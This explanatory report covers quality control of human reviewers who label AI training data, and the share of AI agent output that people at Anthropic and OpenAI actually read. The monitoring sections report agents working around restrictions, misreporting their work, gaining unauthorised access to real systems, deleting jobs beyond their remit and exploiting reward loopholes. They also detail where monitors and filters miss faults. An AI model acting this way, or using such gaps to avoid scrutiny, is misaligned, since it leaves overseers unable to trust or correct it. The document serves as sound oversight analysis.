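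Clear-cut tasks show whether a reviewer is paying attention, but they reveal less about how well that reviewer judges close calls. Chatbots also tend to get them right, so a reviewer who copies from one may pass. Liu and colleagues show mathematically that reviewers acting in their own interest reduce their effort until they only just pass. Quadrupling the number of gold tasks then cuts the remaining uncertainty about who deserves a bonus by only a little more than half, whereas a moderate number would almost settle the question if effort never changed. Liu and colleagues recommend using a few tens to a hundred gold tasks, because workers can more easily game a smaller set.

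### Showing the same reviewer an item twice

A second way to test reviewers needs no right answers. The vendor slips some items into a reviewer's queue twice and counts how often the two verdicts match. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose this for preference comparisons, where comparing a reviewer with an expert works badly. In their model, the chance of a match is

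match = 1/2 + a × (1 − d) / 2

where a is the share of items the reviewer treats carefully, and d measures how much a careful reviewer's verdict wavers between the two showings.

If careful people split 70 to 30 on every comparison, a careful reviewer and an expert would agree only 58% of the time. A reviewer who clicks at random on a fifth of the items would agree with the expert 56.4% of the time. An expert would have to check roughly 10,000 items to tell the two reviewers apart with a 5% risk of error either way. When items are repeated, with a d of 0.1, the careful reviewer gives the same verdict again 95% of the time and the reviewer who sometimes clicks at random does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated items are enough to tell them apart.

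Real comparisons are often less evenly balanced than this example. Liu and colleagues found that, on three of the four datasets they examined, even an ideal expert audit would need about 100 to 500 items per reviewer. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could mean rechecking up to half of a week's work.

Showing a reviewer the same item twice only detects random answers, so a reviewer who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score. The test also fails if the reviewer remembers their first choice, which is more likely with a striking conversation than a routine one.

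### Several reviewers on one item

Vendors also give an item to several people and take the majority verdict. If three reviewers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time: all three are right on 51.2% of items, and exactly two on another 38.4%. If all three copy the same source, they make the same mistakes and the majority is still right only 80% of the time, although the vendor has charged for three reviews.

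Most groups probably fall between these extremes. A common estimate of how many independent votes a group is worth is

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. With ρ at 0.5, three reviewers are worth 1.5 votes.

Recent measurements of ρ come from language models used as judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 combinations of model and prompt, used to label products for online shops, were worth about 2.6 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family or the style of prompt did not remove their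 shared errors. Human reviewers have more varied backgrounds, so these values of ρ may not apply to them. But shared errors are a similar risk in groups where several people secretly consult chatbots, even different ones.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The simplest measure of agreement between reviewers is the share of items they label the same way. This measure is misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 conversations. Both flag the same 10, and each flags 10 more that the other passes. They agree on 980, or 98%, mostly because nearly every conversation is harmless.

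Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers each flag 2% of the same 1,000 conversations and give the same verdict on 98% of them. By chance alone, they would both flag 0.04% and both pass 96.04%, which makes 96.08% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa is a better guide than the 98% figure to how well the pair find faults, since they agree on only 10 of the 30 conversations that either of them flags.

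Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to such measures, notes that alpha works with any number of reviewers and with missing labels. Alpha can also treat a 6 and a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7. That would suit a project like Lily, which uses a scale of one to seven, if several reviewers rated each reply.

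Kappa can also make good work look poor. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated test questions for language models, all three annotators agreed on 84% of the items in one set. Because nearly all the labels fell into one category, the version of kappa for three or more people was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. Gwet's AC1, a measure designed for lopsided labels, was 0.88. In the example of the 1,000 conversations, AC1 would be about 0.98, which would reassure a buyer who mainly wanted harmless conversations left alone but mislead one who wanted to find the dangerous ones.

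A widely used convention treats an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, though James points out that not all researchers accept such thresholds. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, examined error marking by experienced annotators in translations between English and German and between Chinese and English. Alpha for the overall scores was well below 0.667, and the annotators scarcely agreed even on which passages had no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

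Agreement scores also depend on who does the labelling. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) studies arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. Its agreement scores (alpha) ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches with the same task and guidelines, mainly because different people labelled them. A vendor that reports one average for a project could hide differences this large between its teams.

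### Estimating who is reliable

A majority vote gives every reviewer the same weight. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for learning the weights from the labels. It first treats the majority verdict on each item as correct and estimates how often each reviewer calls a faulty item sound or a sound one faulty. It then recalculates the most probable verdicts, giving more weight to the reviewers who seem reliable, and uses the new verdicts to update the error estimates. It repeats these updates until the results stop changing.

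Weighting reviewers' votes by their accuracy can overturn a majority. Suppose one reviewer who is right 90% of the time calls an item faulty, and two who are each right 60% of the time call it sound. If half of all items are faulty, the odds that this one is faulty are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 4 to 1.

A later method, MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), assumes that a worker either knows the answer or guesses according to a personal habit, such as always pressing the first button. It gives each worker a competence score, an estimate of how often they are not guessing. Neither method needs gold tasks, but both need several labels for many of the items. In their usual forms, they also assume that workers' mistakes are independent. If four out of five people copy the same chatbot, the methods will probably rate the fifth as the unreliable one.

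For *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk judge from tweets whether the writer would stay in a city for less than a day, up to 30 days or longer. They collected five judgements for each task and discarded about 30% of all the labels for failed checks or apparent random clicking. They also calculated alpha, a measure of agreement, for each batch. If it was below 0.6, they deleted the work of the person with the lowest MACE competence score and recalculated, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. The final alpha averaged 0.68, and each tweet kept an average of 2.5 labels.

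The alpha of 0.68 is weak evidence of accuracy because the procedure continued until alpha reached at least 0.6. The researchers could not check the labels against the truth because nobody knew how long the writers had really stayed. They also collected labels from language models. Calculating from their published comparison shows that the crowd and the models agreed on only 36% of tweets, below the 46% or so expected by chance given how often each used each label. On most tweets, then, the workers, the models or both were wrong, even though the filtered workers agreed well with each other.

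When the models and the crowd disagreed, the researchers kept the models' answer in 269 cases and the crowd's in 28, and discarded most of the others as too ambiguous. Against the final labels, the crowd's F1 was only 0.37. That doesn't prove the workers did poor work, because many of the final labels came from the models.

Whether filtering for agreement raises accuracy depends on the kind of bad work it removes. In the invented cases below, careful reviewers are right 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. The longer answer is better in 60% of comparisons, and the filter removes the two reviewers who agree least with the rest.

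| Invented team of five | Agreement before | Agreement after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three careful reviewers, two random clickers | 60% | 82% | 74% | 90% |
| Two careful reviewers, three who always pick the longer answer | 73% | 100% | 72% | 60% |

Agreement rises in both teams, but in the second the filter removes the only people who were reading. Filtering is reasonable when most workers are careful and the rest click at random. A vendor can test whether the filter is helping by including gold tasks that the filter does not use and checking whether accuracy on them rises along with agreement.

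### Legitimate disagreement

High agreement can also come from instructions that make the task too simple. If a guideline tells reviewers to mark down every reply that contains an emoji, they will agree on emojis without judging whether the reply was helpful. James distinguishes reliability, which is consistency between reviewers, from validity, which is whether they are measuring the right thing. Low agreement can occur because a question has no single answer.

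Judgements of harm and politeness often belong to this group. James cites research by Lee and colleagues (2024), which found that people in different countries differed widely on which English posts they labelled as hate speech. A developer that hires all its reviewers in one country could get high agreement among them and still produce a model that offends users elsewhere.

When a reviewer disagrees with others, it can be hard to tell whether they are applying a different standard or a poor one. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judging whether posts contained stigma agreed on 62% of them in one round. Agreement fell to 39% in the next round, when a newcomer joined two of them. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of the items, and the other two in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have misunderstood the guidelines,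 or may have noticed slights that the others had learned to overlook. The team settled its differences through discussion and revised the guidelines. Discussion produces one usable set of labels, but it may also hide a real difference in how people read the posts.

Researchers increasingly recommend keeping reviewers' disagreement in the data. One method is the soft label, which records the share of people who chose each answer. If 60 of 100 reviewers find a reply condescending, a majority label treats it the same as one that 99 do. A soft label of 0.6 preserves the difference, so a model can learn that the case is disputed. Another method trains the model to predict how each reviewer would answer, which helps separate a reviewer's general leaning from the difficulty of the item. James's survey of this work concludes that on subjective tasks, keeping the disagreement may be better than forcing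 a single answer. Such data can better represent the population and make models more robust.

Soft labels face two practical objections. The first is cost, since three reviewers are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split from an 80–20 one, and a hundred are too expensive for most items. The second is that a developer must sometimes make a binary decision, such as whether a chatbot answers a dangerous question or refuses it. Somebody still has to choose the threshold, though soft labels show how many people would object to the choice.

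Carelessness can also look like real disagreement, because random clicking produces the same even split as a real dispute. Showing reviewers some items twice helps distinguish the two. A reviewer who holds an unusual view should usually give the same verdict both times, while someone clicking at random on a two-choice task will do so only half the time. A vendor should run this test before dismissing people for low agreement, or it may lose the reviewers who notice what their colleagues overlook.

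### Quality audits

In a quality audit, a second person checks a sample of finished work, so the audit can find no errors even when some exist. If 1% of all items were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. An audit that finds no errors in 300 items therefore puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. For any audit that finds no errors, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of items checked.

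The number of items audited matters more than the percentage. A 10% audit of a 200-item project checks only 20 items, so even if it finds no errors, the error rate could be as high as 14%. Errors that auditors miss raise the upper limit. If auditors catch only 70% of errors, a clean audit of 300 items allows an error rate of up to about 1.4%, rather than 1%.

An audit that clears a project may also be too small to assess the individual reviewers. If 300 audited items are spread evenly over 100 reviewers, each reviewer has three items checked, and someone clicking at random on two-choice tasks would get all three right one time in eight.

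*Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025) describes how the vendor Centific audited a project to label personal information in more than 40,000 texts for 13 language regions. Annotators had to score at least 85% on a qualifying assessment, and at least two of them labelled each text. Centific accepted the work if agreement between their labels reached the region's minimum, which ranged from 85% to 100%. Otherwise the text could go to an expert reviewer. These reviewers examined every flagged case in the small pilot and 50% to 80% of disagreements during training. In production they checked 10% to 15% of the data, because checking more would have taken too much time and money.

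Annotators improved greatly by the project's own standard. For Brazilian Portuguese, the share of personal details they labelled correctly rose from 10.6% in the pilot to 95.9% in production, on a strict measure that required their labels for a text to match the reviewer's in type, number and order. But the standard was an annotator's submission that a Centific reviewer had chosen and, if necessary, corrected. The rise is therefore good evidence that annotators learned to label as the reviewers did, but it does not reveal mistakes that the reviewers made too.

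Sending only disagreements to a reviewer makes good use of expensive time, but it misses the mistakes that annotators share. Suppose annotators disagree on 10% of texts and 30% of those are wrong, while 2% of the texts they agree on are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, and more than a third of the errors are in texts that no reviewer reads. Reviewing a small random sample of the texts they agree on would reveal some of these errors and give an unbiased estimate of how common they are.

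### Activity logs and automatic checks

Activity logs record how long a reviewer spent on an item and what they clicked or typed. They can rule out careful reading but cannot prove it. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read. A reviewer who gives a verdict after 20 seconds cannot have read both answers in full, but one who takes ten minutes may have spent the time on something else, such as a phone call. Yu and colleagues set a minimum of five seconds per task, which would stop only the fastest clicking.

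Data on review time are more useful alongside data on agreement between reviewers. James cites research suggesting that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Hurried reviewers may all rely on the same cue, such as length. If agreement rises while the time per item falls, the buyer should suspect haste before concluding that the team has improved.

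Automatic checks test whether a submission follows the instructions while the worker can still correct it. *RE-AD* (Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system at Uber AI Solutions, the ride-hailing company's data-labelling business. A language model first breaks the instructions into separate rules. Ordinary code then checks rules about format, such as a length of 20 to 150 words for each message. A small model checks simple rules, such as whether the first message contains a greeting, and a larger model judges subjective ones, such as whether the tone is professional. The worker typically gets feedback in 2.3 seconds.

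The Uber team tested the system on artificial conversations, each with one planted violation. It had an overall F1 of 0.749 and a perfect score on format rules. On subjective rules it caught 88% of violations, but only 40% of its flags were correct, so a worker who followed every flag would often change something that was already fine. Uber therefore presents the flags as suggestions that workers can dismiss.

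In a month of real use, annotators accepted 82% of the system's flags and fixed the errors. Malreddy and colleagues treat the other 18% as false alarms because the annotators dismissed them. The people whose work is being checked therefore decide which flags count as correct. Someone in a hurry might accept a wrong flag to avoid an argument or dismiss a correct one to avoid fixing the error. The researchers also acknowledge that practice and changes to the interface may have contributed to the result. The 82% is a share of the flags, so it doesn't measure how many errors the system missed.

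A reviewer can follow the instructions and still judge badly, for example by writing an explanation of the required length in a professional tone but preferring the answer with the wrong drug dose. Automatic checks save auditors from routine corrections and leave them more time to look for such mistakes, but they do not replace the audit.

### Who checks the checkers

Vendors often check their own work, as Centific did. Their checkers may be contractors with the same pay and time limits as the reviewers, in which case haste and fatigue affect both rounds. Checkers may also know less than the person they are checking, as with the Outlier worker's business answer. Vendors have a reason to check honestly because they want to keep their clients. But rejecting work costs a vendor money straight away, while a client may never notice a lenient check.

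Liu and colleagues, in their study of repeated items, point out that a company able to pay experts to inspect hundreds of items per worker could have the experts do the labelling instead. Somebody would still have to assess the experts' work.

*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google study in which professional translators checked and edited the error marks on a set of translations, without changing the translations. They were not told whether the marks were their own, a colleague's or an automatic system's. In one document for each language pair, the researchers added marks on words that nobody had found fault with. The translators should have removed these false marks, but they left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. One translator left 79% unchanged. A vendor could run the same test on its own checkers by adding false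 corrections to work it knows to be sound.

The translators also missed many errors the first time. When they reread their own work, they found additional errors equal to 30% to 41% of the number they had originally marked. When they read a colleague's work, the figure was 55% to 59%. Separate groups of translators agreed more closely about where the errors were after a second reading, which Riley and colleagues take as a sign of better quality. Agreement between separate groups is stronger evidence than agreement within a team that shares a supervisor, though separate groups could still overlook the same errors.

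A developer can test a vendor's reviewers independently by putting gold tasks, which have known correct answers, into a batch without telling the vendor which items they are. Suppose the vendor reports 95% accuracy on its own gold tasks, but its reviewers get only 80% of the developer's 200 hidden tasks right. The margin of error on the 80% is about six percentage points, so luck does not explain the gap. The developer's tasks may be harder, which the developer can check by having its own staff try both sets.

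The other test is blind re-review, in which the developer sends a random sample of finished items to its own staff or to another vendor without showing them the first verdicts. Hiding the verdicts matters because people tend to adopt the labels they see, as Schroeder and colleagues found with labels suggested by GPT-4.

Blind re-review also gives an estimate of the faults that both reviewers missed. In the example of 1,000 conversations, each reviewer flagged 20, including 10 that both flagged. If every flagged conversation was faulty and the reviewers' chances of catching a fault are independent, the first reviewer caught about 50% of faults (10 of the second reviewer's 20). This rate is a direct estimate of c, the share of faults caught, in the formula for effective capacity. On the same assumptions, there are about 40 faults in total (20 × 20 / 10). Together the reviewers found 30, so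 both missed about 10.

With so few faults, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 27% to 73%, though a larger sample would narrow that range. The estimate is also too high if both groups of reviewers overlook the same subtle faults. A larger sample would not correct this, so the second group should ideally differ from the first in training and background.

For both tests, the developer also needs to know which items came from the same person. An anonymous code for each worker is enough. Without one, the developer can estimate the average quality of a batch but can't tell whether the errors come from a few people whose ratings could all be removed.

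## How much AI output a person reads

Most AI output never reaches a human reviewer, and gold tasks, agreement scores and audits measure the quality of review only on the items that do. Output from agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands and editing files, is especially likely to go unreviewed because the record of a single session can fill hundreds of pages. Developers use software to screen these records first, and people read a small part of what it selects.

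### What the percentage is a share of

Coverage is the share of output that a person has read, and a coverage figure means very little unless it is clear which output was counted. The usual process narrows the output in stages. A program scans some or all sessions and flags those that look wrong. Another program discards flags that resemble known false alarms. A model may then summarise what is left, and people read the summaries along with some of the full records.

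In the invented case below, a developer's agents run a million sessions in a week, and its staff read 50 of them.

| Denominator | Sessions | Share that staff read |
|---|---|---|
| All output | 1,000,000 | 0.005% |
| Output scanned by software | 250,000 | 0.02% |
| Flagged output | 2,500 | 2% |
| Output left after filtering | 125 | 40% |

The developer could truthfully publish any of these percentages. The 40% measures how well staff keep up with the alarms they receive. The 0.005% is the chance that somebody reads a session picked at random. It understates the chance that somebody reads a bad session, because the software directs staff to suspicious ones. The size of the gap depends on the quality of the software, which coverage doesn't measure.

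The share of output reviewed also depends on the unit counted. A program that checks one command may also read the steps that led up to it, so scanning 10% of commands can cover more than 10% of an agent's actions. A person who opens a transcript may read all of it or only the passage the software marked.

Some kinds of use are never counted. In February 2026 Anthropic did not monitor how customers used Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security work on classified networks. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's biological classifiers also missed 11 months of traffic from vendors' workers.

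### Anthropic's coding agents in February 2026

Anthropic's February risk report describes how the company checks its employees' sessions in Claude Code, the tool they mostly use when they want Claude to edit files and run commands. A supervising model, Claude Opus 4.5, checked at least 10% of the edits and commands for more than 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A specialist in AI control (the study of how to use a model safely even if it may be working against its users) read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

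The ratio of 20 transcripts to 10,000 flags, or 0.2%, understates how much attention people gave to the agents' work. It leaves out the summaries, and one bad session may raise several flags. Employees also often read or skimmed the code and commands that Claude wrote for them. People reviewed code before it entered the company's shared codebases, including most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models or run infrastructure.

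This last safeguard may have weakened since then. thezvi infers from Anthropic's August risk report that people no longer do most of the company's internal code review.

However, the specialist read far less than 0.2% of all agent output, because most of the actions the supervisor checked raised no flag, and the supervisor did not run on every edit and command.

Reading every flag would take a much larger team. If a transcript takes half an hour to read, 20 a week take 10 hours, while 10,000 a week would take 5,000 hours, or 125 people working 40 hours each. At five minutes per flag, about 21 people could do it. Vendors regularly assemble teams of that size, but few people in a vendor's network would be eligible, because the transcripts contain a developer's internal code and the reader has to recognise sabotage in AI research.

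Employees' approval of individual commands is a weaker check than the number of approvals suggests. Claude Code usually asks for approval before it runs a command the user hasn't already permitted. Anthropic acknowledges that this review appears weak, probably because almost none of the commands are malicious and users stop being careful. Most users also let the tool change code and run simple commands without asking. If one command in 10,000 were harmful and an employee approved 100 a day, the employee would meet a harmful one about every 100 working days. The other 9,999 approvals would all count as completed review, and the employee would learn from them that clicking "yes" is safe.

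### Later figures from Anthropic

By April 2026, the number of transcripts people read had risen to about 50 a week. Anthropic then had two monitors, both running on Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the model's reasoning and replies, but not the user's prompts, for all output from the most common agent tools for most internal users. The other also covered the prompts, but only for a sample that included 25% of the exchanges in which an agent in one of those tools took an action and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use.

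A second stage filtered the flags, removing 95% of those from the monitor that read prompts, and passed about 30 summaries a week to a researcher. The system covered most agent use, but not reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or most evaluations. Anthropic ran separate monitors during reinforcement learning.

The August risk report still gives about 50 transcripts a week. The number may have stayed the same because nothing more needed reading, or because the researchers had no more time. Either way, if the use of agents doubled between April and August, the share that people read would have halved. According to rud.is, roughly half of the text from common agent tools reaches the monitor that reads prompts at some point.

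A monitor may find little if only a small share of traffic is sampled. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating all happened on traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, if exchanges are sampled at random, the monitor has about an 18% chance of seeing at least one exchange from a session of 100.

Another incident left no record for anyone to read. An Anthropic employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents, which were also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it cannot confirm this without a record.

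Anthropic's monitoring of evaluations had a similar gap until the summer. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during tests by an outside organisation. It began investigating only after OpenAI disclosed a separate incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

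### OpenAI's figures

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures on the monitoring of its own coding agents. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article written by a person with help from Claude, summarises the company's post. Over about five months, a software monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its commands, and assigned a severity level within 30 minutes of the interaction ending. Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unmonitored.

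About 1,000 conversations reached moderate severity and went to people for review. Many came from OpenAI's own tests. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for cases such as a model coherently scheming against its developer.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, software scanned more than 99.9% of sessions and people received at most one in 20,000. People received about 45 a week, close to the 50 transcripts that Anthropic's researchers read. But OpenAI's figure is for conversations sent for review, some of which may have needed only a glance.

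People probably never looked at most of the misbehaviour the monitor recorded. OpenAI classed three kinds as common: working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding uncertainty. "Common" meant less than 1% of traffic. If the three together appeared in only 0.1% of 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000 sessions, 20 times the number escalated. Leaving mild cases to software is reasonable if it rates severity accurately, but a serious case that it rates too low can stay out of the human queue even though the monitor detected it.

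### Staff and contractors

The people who read these transcripts appear to be employees. Anthropic refers to its own AI control researchers, and OpenAI's alerts go to its safety oversight and security incident teams. The figures therefore cover a small group of specialists inside each company and should not be added to the hours vendors supply.

Contractors have a different role in the review of users' conversations. On Project Lily, they add to the software's scanning when they pass on a possible safety problem. Hundreds of people reading chats for tone may notice a threat that software missed, but they read the conversations the project needs for training, which may not be the ones where threats are likely. Another team then decides what to do, and its capacity doesn't grow when OpenAI adds contractors to Lily.

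The changes Anthropic announced after the summer's incidents rely mainly on software. A new classifier monitors evaluations as they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Some training environments remain paused until somebody checks them by hand.

From April, Anthropic redirected about 150 of its own product engineers to related work on security, reliability and privacy, and most teams had finished by early summer. Reassigning staff gives a company people who already know its systems, but it takes them away from their usual jobs.

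### The case for a small human team

Supporters of machine triage can argue that a few dozen readings a week are enough because software has already read the rest. The conclusion depends on three premises:

- The scanner misses few serious faults in the output that it receives.
- The filter discards false alarms without discarding many true ones.
- People stay alert enough to recognise a serious fault when it reaches them.

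A fault also has to occur in output that the scanner receives at all. For a team that reads everything left after filtering, the share of serious faults it catches is

caught = v × m × f × c

where v is the share of faults that occur in scanned output, m is the share of those that the scanner flags, f is the share of true flags that survive the filter, and c is the share that the reader recognises. With 90% for v and m, 80% for f and 70% for c, the team would catch about 45% of serious faults. Hiring more readers would not change v, m or f.

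### How much the scanner misses

Scanners have done well in tests. In February, Anthropic's supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks, and 98% to 100% of the examples in two smaller sets from outside researchers. It also caught all five real transcripts that staff had edited to contain bad behaviour.

Artificial examples may be easier to catch than real ones. In April, the version of Anthropic's monitor that read prompts and reasoned before deciding caught every artificial transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that showed recklessness or a security risk. With only seven real cases, the result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

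OpenAI's monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through internal channels, and others they had not. This is useful evidence about conspicuous faults, but it doesn't show how often the monitor misses subtle ones, because employees would probably miss many of those too. According to AiNews, OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently estimate the rate of missed cases in real traffic. The monitor was perfect in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code secretly, but OpenAI considers that test unrealistically simple in many ways.

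People can check a scanner by reading material it did not select. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from training and automated tests. They chose a substantial minority of these by random sampling, text searches and other methods that did not rely on the scoring models, and they found few important cases that the models had missed. This supports the first premise for those settings, though a few dozen hours of reading would seldom turn up a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions.

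### What the filter throws away

There is less evidence about filters, and it is less reassuring. By February, Anthropic had tested its supervisor but not the filter that followed. In April it planted five examples of bad behaviour in a day's traffic, and four got through the second stage to a researcher. With five examples, the true share that gets through could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic had not run a similar test on the filter for its other monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many true cases each change removed.

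This stage also filtered out real cases. Claude Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached the researchers. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage focused on the routes to catastrophe that most concern the company, though it says it would have wanted to see these cases. Whether the filter failed depends partly on which faults the developer asked it to keep, since a filter designed to find sabotage can correctly exclude an accidental deletion.

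According to thezvi's reading of the risk report, by August the second stage of filtering was cutting false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the true alarms. He thinks this may be tolerable if the losses are random, because a model that misbehaves repeatedly would still be caught eventually. The danger is greater if the filter always discards the same kind of fault, because it would then miss that fault however often it recurred.

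### Attention when faults are rare

Psychologists found long before AI monitoring that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects in a task modelled on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target come to expect none, and tend to stop looking sooner.

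Some of these misses may be slips that people would correct if they could. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people change their previous answer, which removed much of the effect. But the problem remained for some targets in a later study by Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009), *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. A researcher reading last week's transcripts can go back and correct a slip, but an employee who approves a command that then deletes a file cannot.

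Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice or on the absence of an alert, is a related problem. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that announced most events but missed some. Those students responded to 59% of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid responded to 97% of them. In machine triage, the same reliance can affect a whole company if staff assume that an unflagged session is safe.

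Reviewers who rely on the machine's verdict can also accept false alarms, as one would expect from Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with suggested labels. Summaries may make this worse because a model has already selected which details to include.

These laboratory results come from image searches that take seconds, so they don't transfer exactly to reading transcripts, which takes minutes and requires reasoning. Still, Anthropic's explanation of why people approve commands carelessly closely matches the finding on rare targets.

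Reviewers can also fail when faults are fairly common. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating environments for reinforcement learning faster than its systems could check them. Software flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to decide what to do with each. When Anthropic froze changes for about a month in April, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Yet human reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic has not said how many correct flags were dismissed, or why. Flags were common enough that the rarity of faults is unlikely to be the whole explanation for these mistakes. Haste or unclear criteria may have contributed, and the company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing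 a flag.

### When machine triage works

Filtering can help human attention as well as harm it. Suppose a developer runs ten million sessions in five months, and 100 of them contain a serious fault. The scanner catches 91 of these and also flags 1% of the sessions without a serious fault, or about 100,000. A filter cuts the false alarms by a factor of 185. In the table below, readers miss 30% of faults in the unfiltered queue and 16% in the filtered ones, based on the experiment on rare targets.

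| Invented case | Sessions people read | Serious faults among them | Faults people catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read every flag | About 100,000 | 91 | 64 |
| Filter keeps 80% of true flags | 614 | 73 | 61 |
| Filter keeps 40% of true flags | 577 | 36 | 31 |

With the better filter, people catch nearly as many faults while reading less than 1% as many sessions. The queue is about 28 sessions a week, fewer than Anthropic's researchers read, so a small team could be enough. With the worse filter, the workload hardly changes and the team would look just as well staffed, but it would catch half as many faults. A larger team reading the same queue could catch at most five more, because the other faults never reach the queue.

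The case for a small team therefore depends most on what share of true cases the filter keeps, and the published evidence is thinnest on that point. Five planted examples can reveal a filter that discards nearly everything, but they are too few to distinguish one that keeps 80% of true cases from one that keeps 40%. Planting 100 varied examples would give a margin of error of about eight to ten percentage points at those rates, and the developer could repeat the test whenever it changed the filter.

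Some of the planted examples should reach the human readers. If a team reads 50 real transcripts a week, adding five planted ones would ensure that at least 9% of the transcripts it reads contain a fault. The planted transcripts would serve as gold tasks and give the readers a reason to keep looking. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Staff should also read a few sessions that raised no flag. Reading 50 a week, or 2,600 a year, would probably reveal any common failure that the scanner misses. The chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 sessions would be less than 3%, so for the rarest failures a developer has to rely on planted examples and on how closely they resemble real ones.

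## Whether weak review changes the trained model

Careless review during training may cause some of the faults in a model's output that monitoring later misses. The argument is that training pushes a model towards the answers reviewers chose, and weak review makes those choices worse, so the model gets worse too.

Weak review can make the trained model worse, because reviewers' choices steer training and careless reviewers choose worse answers. It doesn't always do so, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. The damage depends on how many labels are wrong, and even more on whether the mistakes tend to be of the same kind.

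### Random and hostile labels

Suppose a careful reviewer prefers answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share q of reviewers click at random instead. The share of votes for A is then

observed = (1 − q) × p + q × 1/2

Reviewers who deliberately choose the worse answer vote for A only when a careful reviewer would have voted for B. If they make up the share q, the result is

observed = (1 − q) × p + q × (1 − p)

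With p at 80% and q at 30%, random clickers lower A's share of the votes to 71% (56% + 15%), and hostile reviewers lower it to 62% (56% + 6%). A wins either way. Subtracting one half from both sides gives A's lead over an even split:

- With random clickers, observed − 1/2 = (1 − q) × (p − 1/2).
- With hostile reviewers, observed − 1/2 = (1 − 2q) × (p − 1/2).

Random clicking can therefore shrink a lead but not reverse it. Hostile reviewers can reverse it only if they outnumber the careful ones. If one reviewer in 300 picked bad answers on purpose, as one of Cox's contractors sometimes did, the 80% would fall to 79.8%.

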